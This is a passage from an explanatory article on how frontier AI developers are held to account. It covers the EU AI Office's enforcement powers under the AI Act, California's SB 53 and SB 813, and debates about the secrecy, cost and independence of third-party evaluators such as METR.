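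### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office doesn't need an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through it, using three main powers:

- **Article 91:** It can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation has to include the computing used for training, so officials can ask for the total and how the provider calculated it.
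- **Article 92:** It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- **Article 93:** It can ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses access or gives misleading information faces fines. The Commission can also use what it learns to designate a model as having systemic risk, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement with Anthropic.

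The scientific panel can prompt such a decision by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Their alerts would be most useful for highly capable models below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3.

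The office's first formal requests, on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, saw them as a change from the very cooperative supervision before August. He wrote that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

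As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. If it does, its testers will face the same problems with elicitation and refusals as other evaluators. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't show which of a provider's choices were matters of judgment, and suggests that the office publish a standard list of such choices for every provider to explain. Officials could then see, for example, where companies differ on whether to count refusals as successes.

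The EU may put assessors inside companies. Hungary has proposed sending EU safety teams into frontier labs, Martino Lena reports, and the European AI Office is organizing a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

California relies much more on the companies. In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the state trust developers to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the developers' claims. They say this requires stronger evaluation and assessment organizations, and that the state must get enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 itself does little of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement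 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

California's legislature has since passed SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028, The Next Web reported in September. Certification could establish which organizations are qualified, but it would not by itself determine how much access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labeling each assessment with its level would let the public know how much weight to give it.

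The objection about secrecy is the hardest to answer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of the company's research, saying it could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly if publication would speed up the research that the threshold is meant to warn about. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to give regulators the unredacted report.

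Companies can pay for evaluations more easily than independent assessors can. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent work. METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free credits from the companies, so it still depends on them.

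Staffing is a tighter limit. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR is now working at OpenAI as well. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. People with that expertise often move between the companies and the organizations that study them. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

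Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Wijk and colleagues provide some support for this worry. They wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

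METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that its ties to the company have not made it docile. The objection about authority is stronger, because it would apply to any assessor, however independent. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators. No regulator had to approve either decision.
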